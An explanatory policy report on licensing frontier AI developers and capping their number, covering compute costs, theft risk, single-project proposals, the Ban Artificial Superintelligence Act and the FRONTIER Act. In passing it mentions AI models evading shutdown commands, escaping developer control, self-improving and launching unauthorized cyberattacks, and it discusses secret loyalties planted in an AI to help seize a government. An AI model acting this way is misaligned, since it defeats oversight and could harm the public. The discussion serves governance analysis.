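# Licensing Frontier AI Developers and Limiting Their Number

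## What a frontier AI license is and how it can limit the number of developers

A frontier AI license is a government permission that an organization would need before training or releasing an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Organizations that train such models are called frontier developers. The idea has been part of mainstream politics since May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for an agency to license large AI efforts. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an outline of legislation that would require risk assessments before training and let the government block unsafe models, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Some members of Congress want to go further and outlaw superintelligent AI.

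US law contains no such license yet. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will start annual independent audits in 2028, according to Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Federal measures remain voluntary. A 2026 paper from the Hoover Institution notes that the executive order of June 2026, which invites developers to share models with federal evaluators, expressly states that it must not be read as a basis for mandatory licensing.

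Some advocates of licensing want only a few developers, or just one, to receive licenses. Others set no limit on the number but propose rules that could have the same result. Knowing how many frontier developers there are now, and what already keeps others out, helps distinguish the two kinds of proposal.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, code and images and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. The developer then trains it further on instructions and on problems with checkable answers. Training takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips running in parallel in data centers.

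The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on computing. Developers also pay for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are modelled figures with wide margins of error, but they suggest that a license attached to the final run alone would miss most of the spending that leads up to it. A company that learns from the leaders which experiments worked could, in theory, skip much of that spending. MiniMax's higher share fits that theory but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu call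 the evidence inconclusive.

The number of frontier developers depends on how the term is defined. Five American organizations lead in computing capacity. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates their capacity in December 2025 in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Epoch AI's definition of a frontier developer, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), also includes organizations with fewer resources whose models compete globally, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon may also qualify, since little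 is public about the size of their own efforts.

Other measures give larger numbers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of them offered the best performance available at some price, compared with two about three years earlier. That measure takes price into account as well as performance, so it includes companies whose models are not among the most advanced. Researchers can work with a loose definition, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no formal criteria for the companies in its database of firms near the frontier. But a law that capped the number of developers at five would have to define which developers count.

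### What keeps others out already

Chips are the most obvious barrier. Demand for them exceeds supply, and rental prices per chip-hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The data centers that house them also need a lot of power. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, OpenAI's capacity would cost about $70 billion to build and equip, though most of it belongs to cloud companies that rent it out.

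Renting computing capacity spares a developer the cost of building it but can commit the developer to paying for machines it doesn't use. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, in the Hindustan Times, reports from the company's prospectus that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Since the end of 2025 Anthropic has committed $417 billion to future capacity, and it must make many of those payments whether or not it uses the machines. Amodei has said that a growth forecast that is off by one year could bankrupt a company in his position. Lenders have so far been willing to lend, and an Epoch AI study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the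 immediate obstacle to its growth. A newcomer without Anthropic's revenue would be unlikely to get the same terms.

The suppliers of computing power are another barrier to entry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic and sell its models to their customers, while also building or selling competing models. Two of them are among Anthropic's largest investors. A new developer must therefore buy computing power, its main input, from companies that have reasons to favor its competitors.

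Developers also spend heavily on staff. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that hardware had made up 47–67% of the cost of developing earlier frontier models, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff share has probably fallen since then because computing budgets have grown so much, but leading researchers remain scarce. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered some of them very large pay packages.

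These barriers are highest at the frontier. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026.

### How a license differs from other rules

In this report, a license is permission that the law requires before an activity may begin and that the authority can refuse or withdraw. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, calls licensing "an act of exclusion" in his Brookings essay *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), since the law stops everyone who lacks a license. A license also imposes duties on its holder. Wheeler's example is the English Ale Houses Act of 1552, under which Parliament used licenses to control disorder in pubs. Landlords got protection from unlicensed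 competitors and in return became responsible for how their drinkers behaved.

Other policy instruments either do not exclude developers or exclude them later. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, treat disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as the four dominant proposals for AI regulation in the United States and examine whether each is feasible. Liability, which makes developers pay for harm, is another option. The table shows when each one applies in a model's life, from chip purchases through training and release to public use.

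| Instrument | What the law demands | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| License | Permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw | Before the purchase of chips, before training or before release, depending on the law |
| Pre-release approval | Permission to release a finished model | After training, before release |
| Registration | Notice to an authority, which cannot refuse | Usually around the start of training |
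| Audit | Examination by an outside party | At any stage, often every year |
| Liability | Compensation for harm | After someone has used the model and harm has followed |

By the time a developer asks for approval to release a model, the model already exists, the developer's staff may be using it, and a thief could copy it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear regulation handles a similar problem by requiring one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The paper proposes that AI developers make their safety case, a structured argument that the model will be safe to release, before development starts. This is harder for AI than for reactors because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas a reactor's design fixes most of its behavior in advance.

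A license also requires a developer that hears nothing from the authority to wait, whereas Anthropic's draft federal bill would let it go ahead. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each large developer and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, but the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. By the definition above, this is an audit system backed by the possibility of a court order, and it excludes no developer at the outset.

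### Four routes to a limit

The simplest way to limit the number of developers is a numerical cap, a fixed maximum number of licenses. Suppose a statute creates five licenses, and the five largest developers take them. Even if a sixth company has ample money and better security than any of the five, it must wait until one of them gives up or loses its license.

A cap by effect limits the number of developers through the cost, discretion or scarcity built into a license, without setting a maximum.

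Even if anyone who qualifies gets a license, the cost of holding one can limit the number of developers. Suppose every holder must maintain a permanent audit team, a certified data center and a yearly program of tests, at $100 million a year. That would equal 2% of OpenAI's 2024 research computing budget of $5 billion, but 71% of MiniMax's $141 million. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists the high fixed cost of certification and continuous audit among the barriers to entry in AI. A Stanford policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing could consolidate the market in a handful of well-resourced companies, and adds that registration, disclosure and audits raise many of the same concerns.

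Advocates reply that the rules need not apply to small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes applying them only above a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, and raising the threshold over time. It argues that the burden on the industry would stay light because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. The threshold addresses the concern about small firms that intend to stay small, but it does less for a firm that wants to catch up, which would face the full burden as soon as it crossed the threshold and became a rival to the leaders.

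An agency with broad discretion can limit the number of developers without refusing any of them a license. Suppose an agency may license any applicant it judges "able to develop AI safely", and it approves four companies in its first year. A fifth submits much the same documents, and the agency asks for more evidence. The company complies, the agency asks again, and after two years the company's investors put their money elsewhere. A law with precise criteria would prevent this, but the field lacks such criteria. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* notes that AI has no widely adopted technical standards or certification regimes, and the Stanford brief estimates that a licensing regime would take months, if not years, to establish. Until then, officials have to rely on their own judgment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that approval procedures contain enough legal safeguards for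 aggrieved developers, but an appeal helps much less against delay than against a refusal.

The remaining way a license can limit the number of developers is by controlling access to a scarce input. Suppose ten companies pass every test, but only licensees may buy the newest chips, and a year's supply fills four frontier-sized data centers. If the government allots the chips to the four companies with the longest compliance records, the other six hold valid licenses they cannot use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the first part of this arrangement. It would make access to the latest chips conditional on accepting oversight, as an incentive to join, and the incentive works because the chips are scarce.

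License checks could also be built into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would not perform very large training runs without a cryptographic license, a digital permission that only the authority can issue. The license could expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by not renewing it. If the device needed a current license for every use, the authority could shut it off remotely. A less restrictive version would always allow a basic set of safe operations. The paper also describes an option in which a license from any one of several governments would be enough, which would make it harder for a single government to cap the number of developers.

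### When a cap changes anything

A cap reduces the number of frontier developers only if more would otherwise operate than it allows. A law that allows eight would keep out twelve if there would otherwise be twenty, but none if there would otherwise be five. In the second case, anything the law achieves would come from the duties attached to the licenses. The argument for or against a cap therefore depends on a forecast of how many developers there would be without it.

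The evidence is mixed. The OECD found that a developer stays among the best offers at a given price for only a few months, and newcomers have displaced established firms from those places. The five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but the leaders' share is growing. In Epoch AI's illustration, if Anthropic and OpenAI started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years. The OECD also expects the risks to competition to intensify, as the leaders gain from scale and from their ties to cloud and chip suppliers.

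The effect of a cap depends on its size and on which developers it covers. At the frontier, costs may keep the number of developers at about five for some years, so a cap of five would change the total little. It would, however, prevent newcomers from replacing license holders that had fallen behind. A cap of two would force existing developers to stop or merge. A cap that also covered companies a few months behind the leaders would restrict the number immediately, because dozens of developers already work at that level.

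### Oversight and entrenchment

A cap on the number of developers affects how closely a regulator can oversee them. An agency that watches five companies, each with one or two major training runs a year, can get to know their staff, sites and methods in a way it could not with forty-seven. Whether it would act firmly on that knowledge is less certain, because a regulator with only five licensees would find it hard to shut one down.

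The other is how far a cap entrenches incumbents, the firms already established when the rule takes effect. Wheeler answers from his experience with the FCC, which issues and enforces more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum. In his account, these licenses became a blunt tool that protected the holders' rights better than it helped supervise their conduct. Broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. Exclusive rights gave the holders economic power, which they turned into political power. Wheeler also doubts that exclusion would work in AI, since anyone can download an open model, much as anyone can set up a pirate radio station with a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He would keep the safety standards and the dedicated agency from Altman's proposal and apply them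 to every provider.

His case is strong on what holders do with a license but weaker on whether AI resembles radio. Spectrum licenses began as a way to stop signals from interfering with one another. The airwaves are scarce by nature, while frontier AI is scarce for now because it is expensive. Advocates of a cap also want it because they think each additional developer adds danger, which was never the complaint about radio stations.

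## The case for allowing only a few developers

Advocates of allowing only a few developers expect the most capable AI models to help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks. They argue that each additional developer adds to the risk, even if it is competent and well-meaning, because it is another place where a thief could copy a model, an experiment could go wrong or a manager could break an agreement.

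### Why each additional developer might add danger

A trained model is a file of parameters, also called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and nobody can take it back. If each of n developers has a 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95^n. This is 5% for one developer, 10% for two, 23% for five and 40% for ten. The 5% is invented, but the chance of at least one theft rises with the number of developers in the same way for any fixed risk per developer. The formula also covers accidents and defection. If five developers agree to stop training at some level of capability, the agreement fails as soon as one of them continues.

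The formula overstates the benefit of a smaller field if developers share weaknesses. Several rent machines from the same cloud companies, so one flaw could expose several models at once, and removing one developer would reduce the risk by less. The formula also holds the risk per developer constant as the number of developers falls. Advocates think the risk per developer would fall too, because strong security is expensive and few people can provide it.

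RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of AI models on five levels. In September 2024, when Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop organized cybercriminals and disloyal employees. The top levels concern attacks by foreign states, and Belfield thinks companies may need help from intelligence agencies to reach them. Those agencies can lend only a limited number of specialists. Guards, vetted staff and isolated networks are also expensive, and they cost a site the same whether it holds one model or five. If five developers each had a 5% yearly risk of theft, and merging them into one cut that developer's risk to 2%, the chance of a theft somewhere each year would drop from 23% to 2%.

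Advocates also expect developers to race less if there are fewer of them. A developer that thinks a competitor will release first has a reason to cut its testing short. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organization Forethought accepts that racing makes it harder to invest in safety and to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most valuable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) But Forethought doubts that merging projects would help as much as advocates expect, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation can slow several projects without merging them. Competitors also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products. Researchers use formal models of racing to study which effect is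 larger, and Forethought calls the balance unclear.

The non-proliferation argument extends the concern about theft to everyone who might want a dangerous model, since fewer sources should mean that fewer criminals and hostile states obtain one. Belfield borrows this reasoning from the control of nuclear materials. He thinks AI may be easier to control in one respect, because many steps in its supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts have 6 to 59 each. A few governments could therefore deny advanced chips to most of the world.

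The analogy is weaker once a model exists, because a model, unlike enriched uranium, can spread as a download. Other developers can also reach the same capabilities without stealing a model. Open-weight developers have recently trailed the leaders by about four months, so a limit that applied only to the leaders might delay a dangerous capability by less than half a year. Issuing only a few licenses does little for non-proliferation unless the law also stops everyone else from reaching the same level. Most proposals for a small field therefore permit one or a few developers and prohibit the rest.

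### Plans that lead to a single project

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most restrictive plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). States would jointly create and support one consortium, which would in effect hold the world's only license to develop advanced AI. Each member state would forbid anyone else to develop it, but companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The members would share what the consortium produced.

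Hausenloy and his colleagues did not address whether states would agree to this, or which rules would enforce the moratorium. Those omissions matter because the benefit depends on nearly everyone joining. If the United States joined and China did not, the consortium would still face one rival developer.

ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, published a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. Governments would first pass national laws prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years, along with capabilities that could lead to it, such as AI that improves itself or escapes its developer's control. Regulators would license training runs above a set amount of computing power. Later, states would set up an international oversight body and a joint laboratory, and only that laboratory could carry out the largest permitted training runs. The plan does not set the number of licensed companies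 below that level, which would depend on how strictly regulators applied the prohibitions.

Belfield's plan would reach a single Western project in steps. Companies would first notify their governments of training runs above 10^26 operations. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they already do for some biological experiments and rocket launches. Regulators could also refuse to authorize a finished model's release. Meanwhile, the United States and its allies would start a pilot project with private companies and increase their investment if it went well. They would then direct the newest chips to the partnership as an incentive for the remaining projects to join, reducing the number of projects from about four to one. Finally, they would seek agreements with adversaries.

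Belfield expects few developers mainly because of cost. He notes that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The data center would draw about five gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If only the richest companies and states can afford that, he would prefer an alliance to own the project. He thinks such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single state.

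Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if more computation stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train efficiently across scattered sites. Timing is also a problem, because he expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, while the argument for limiting the number of developers is most urgent if dangerous models arrive soon.

### A ban, a pause and a charter

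The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 is the only one of these plans that has reached a legislature. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

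The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, start a pause at once, and begin licensing when the pause ends. Sanders and Casar's short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, presents the ban and the pause but mentions no permit. This is compatible with Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, which describes a licensing system, because the provisions apply at different times. Under that system, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and each model would need approval before deployment. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that once the pause ends, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

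The sponsors' documents define superintelligence in two ways. Their summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so no charter could cover a human-level system. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, which would let a chartered company build AI up to roughly human level. Stan reports much the same definition from the bill's text. The summary and the press release also count any system able to disempower humanity as superintelligence, however it performs on other tasks.

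The bill would also ban systems that show precursors of superintelligence, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. This ban could affect today's developers more. These precursors include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear or biological weapons and improving themselves. The sponsors complain in their press release that existing models can hack into computers and automate research. If the department read the list strictly, some current models might be illegal until their developers removed those abilities under the department's supervision. The number of companies that could keep operating would then depend on how well they could remove an ability from a trained model.

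The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the secretary of the new department would adjust every year. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about twice as much by Belfield's figures, so the threshold would also cover models trained with less computation than GPT-4. Belfield's own threshold is ten times higher than the pause's. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not deploy unreleased ones. Because fine-tuning adapts an existing model through further training, the rule would also stop many routine updates.

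The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, rather than ending on a date fixed by Congress. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by rushing appointments and accepting weak rules. Either way, much of the power over the industry would pass to whoever staffed the department.

The charter is a license that would be required in addition to approval for individual models. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperable. For violations, the sponsors propose what they call a corporate death penalty, which would let the government dissolve a company and take its assets. Decision-makers who acted recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison, and other employees could face a 10-year ban from the industry.

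The sponsors set no maximum number of charters and do not argue that having only a few developers is safer. Sanders objects that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" write their own rules, but licensing might increase that concentration of power. The bill still belongs among proposals to limit numbers because it would stop all covered training at first and could then readmit only companies able to satisfy a new and cautious department.

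Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a Google DeepMind engineer, who spoke for himself. The article also described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The November 3 elections improved those odds but did not make passage likely. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Democrats won both chambers and that the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, said a pause and a ban should top the party's agenda. The Standard reports that Casar's version is in the House oversight committee and Sanders's is in the Senate commerce committee. Both will lapse when the new Congress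 convenes in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The bill would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring found bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI legislation but concluded that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. The firm expects related proposals from Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, and from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, whose framework would also prohibit AI systems that design more capable AI systems.

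The election gives only limited evidence of public support for such a law. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the opposition to data centers to electricity bills and noise, which licensing a few developers would not address.

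### Whether any proposal defends a number

The four proposals assign the decision to different authorities and would leave different numbers of developers.

| Proposal | Who decides | What needs permission | Threshold | Developers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states | All advanced AI development | Enforcement rules left open | One |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, then an international body | Large training runs | Amount of computing power | No number for licensed companies; one joint laboratory for the largest runs |
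| Allied partnership | The United States and its allies | Frontier training runs, with access to new chips as the incentive | 10^26 operations, rising over time | One Western project, down from about four |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Building or selling advanced AI, then each release | 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly | No covered training during the pause; no stated limit on charters afterwards |

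None of these papers defends a specific cap above one, such as three or five. The two that settle on a single project justify it mainly by the kind of institution that would run it. Hausenloy and his colleagues want an exclusive consortium because they see development outside it as the danger. Belfield compares his partnership with projects run by large companies or single states, but not with two or three partnerships under the same rules.

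The theft formula cannot determine how many developers to license either. Its estimate of risk rises with every developer, so by itself it always supports allowing fewer, down to none. A case for five licenses would have to show what a fifth developer adds, such as a check on the other four or cheaper services, and why a sixth would do more harm than good. Forethought's comparison of one project with several gives the fullest account of what additional developers contribute.

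### One Western project or several

In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought asks what would change if all frontier development in the United States and allied countries moved into one project. It says that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

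They find the effect on the race with China hard to predict. Pooling Western chips could speed up American development and widen the American lead, which would let the United States slow down later, when the risks were greatest, without falling behind. But China might centralize its own efforts in response, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. One large project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find a pause harder to defend politically, even with a comfortable lead.

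The effect on security is also mixed. A single project would have more money for protection and closer access to government expertise. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might strike earlier and with more resources. In the earlier example, five developers that each had a 5% yearly risk of theft had a 23% yearly risk of at least one theft between them. A merged project would be no safer if the additional attacks raised its own risk to 23%. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could require or provide strong security at several companies without merging them. Forethought thinks centralization is more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources and would have a stronger motive.

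The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. If several companies sell advanced AI, each has a reason to offer good products widely and cheaply, so people outside the companies gain capabilities too. A single project would lack that incentive and could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outside experts would also be able to notice misconduct. Forethought is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, hidden behavior that makes an AI system serve one person or group. Someone who planted such loyalties in the only advanced system could use it to help seize a government. Rival developers with comparable expertise would have a better chance of exposing the plot, and the government could use their systems to resist it.

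A single project would also grow closer to the government. Forethought reasons that there is only one president, with limited time, so the government could work more closely with each project if there were fewer of them. The government would gain influence over the project and the project would gain access to the state's resources, so each would be less able to check the other.

Forethought considers remedies such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or restricting the project's lobbying and media investments. It doubts that these would last, because a monopoly would sell good products only while policy required it to, whereas companies in a competitive market must do so to survive. It also asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

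Forethought doubts that a government could keep a single project within its rules, but thinks it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing among several. Advocates of a single project can reasonably reply that if law is too weak to bind one company, it may be too weak to bind five, especially when they can lobby together. Forethought's greater confidence in regulating several companies is partly justified, since they would be watched by rivals as well as regulators. But that helps only while the rivals remain comparable, because a company that pulled far ahead could ignore the others much as a monopoly would. Forethought accepts that centralizing would matter less if power were going to concentrate anyway. Belfield's cost projections suggest that it may, as does Epoch AI's illustration in which two companies reach about 80% of the world's AI computing power within five years.

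The reply is stronger for a project that several governments control. Much of Forethought's concern is about integration with the US government, and a consortium whose members could block one another would reduce that concern. Neither the Multinational AGI Consortium nor an allied partnership would depend on one president as an American national project would. But the United States would lead Belfield's partnership, and voting rights would offer its allies limited protection if all the data centers were on American soil, where the government could seize them. The allies could ask to keep some of the machines, or a copy of the weights, on their own territory, but each additional copy would also have to be protected from theft.

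Forethought's objection is also weaker against a cap of four or five than against a single project. Four licensed companies could still compete for customers and expose each other's misconduct, but if they stopped, newcomers could not replace them. A cap of that size would give up some of the promised security and leave most of the rivalry in place, because four companies can race almost as hard as eight.

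## The case for licensing conduct without limiting numbers

Most licensing proposals set no limit on the number of developers. Their supporters want the law to set rules of conduct and to grant a license to every developer that follows them, whether that is three or thirty.

The theft formula that favors a small field can also support this view. If a security standard cut the yearly risk of each of ten developers from 5% to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 40% to 18%, below the 23% for five developers without the standard. Matching a single well-guarded project would be much harder, because if that project had a 2% risk, each of five developers would need a risk of about 0.4%. Supporters of open entry therefore also rely on benefits that the formula leaves out, such as rivals who can expose misconduct.

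### Licenses for developers, 2023 to 2025

Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave an early account of frontier licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought licenses might be excessive for the models of 2023 but could become justified if later models posed severe risks to public safety. A license to deploy a model widely would resemble the licenses common in other high-risk industries. Because a dangerous model might do harm without a wide release, they also suggested a license to develop models. A development license could require a developer to protect its models from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess risks before starting a new training run.

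In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), applicants would have needed programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse-incident reporting, and the regulator could have audited applicants. The senators published a short framework but did not turn it into a licensing bill.

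Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues proposed a narrower license in April 2024, covering only extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Developers would have had to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations and get a license before releasing it. Their bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in December 2024 and would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed within weeks when that Congress ended, and Romney retired at the same time.

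*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed licensing design of the period. Borrowing from aircraft certification, it would require the largest projects to get approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. It acknowledges that a developer might deploy without permission, and that regulators lack reliable experiments and an agreed standard for when a model is ready.

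Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deployment, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill is closer to registration than to licensing. The department would also draft a plan for permanent oversight, which could include nationalization. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse in January 2027.

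### Licensing the auditors instead

In 2026 lawmakers began proposing to license the auditors of AI developers instead of the developers themselves. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the first federal version, a discussion draft from June. Under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, would license "independent verification organizations", and large frontier developers would have to hire one to audit them.

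The idea's main champion is Fathom, the nonprofit that developed it. Fathom (2026) argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should set a goal and let competing verifiers improve the methods. The government would withdraw the license of a verifier whose work failed. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, also favors keeping technical standards out of the statute. This approach is a reasonable answer to the lack of accepted standards that would hamper a licensing agency, but it leaves the judgment to private organizations chosen by their clients.

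The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, grew out of the June draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. It sorts developers into three tiers by size, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
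| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | File a yearly ownership statement and pay a fee; publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

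Under the bill, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current ownership statement. This is a registration duty rather than a license, because the bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete statement.

A verifier would apply for the license by submitting its tests, methods and staff qualifications to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. A developer would meet the standard if its model's expected benefits outweighed the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Two competent verifiers could weigh a likely medical advance against a small chance of a biological attack and reach opposite conclusions.

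Once hired, the verifier would have access to the developer's staff, records and systems, including models that the developer uses only internally. It would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommended fix, and the verifier would then have seven more days to judge whether the response is enough.

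The under secretary must revoke a verifier's license if a model it approved proves too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But developers can choose among verifiers, which rewards leniency, and the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

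### The power to suspend a model

Suppose a verifier concludes that a developer's defenses would not stop a determined thief, but knows of no planned theft. The developer must answer the report and publish a redacted copy, and the under secretary can order another assessment. But rejecting the verifier's advice is not on the bill's list of punishable violations, and the government can halt the work only once the danger is imminent. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to be able to close such gaps earlier.

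If the danger is imminent, the verifier has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who can suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The process has two stages:

- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the secretary serves it. It lasts at most 45 days, and the developer has 10 days to request a hearing. Courts cannot review it at this stage, except on constitutional grounds.
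- A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it with a new finding each time. The developer can then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

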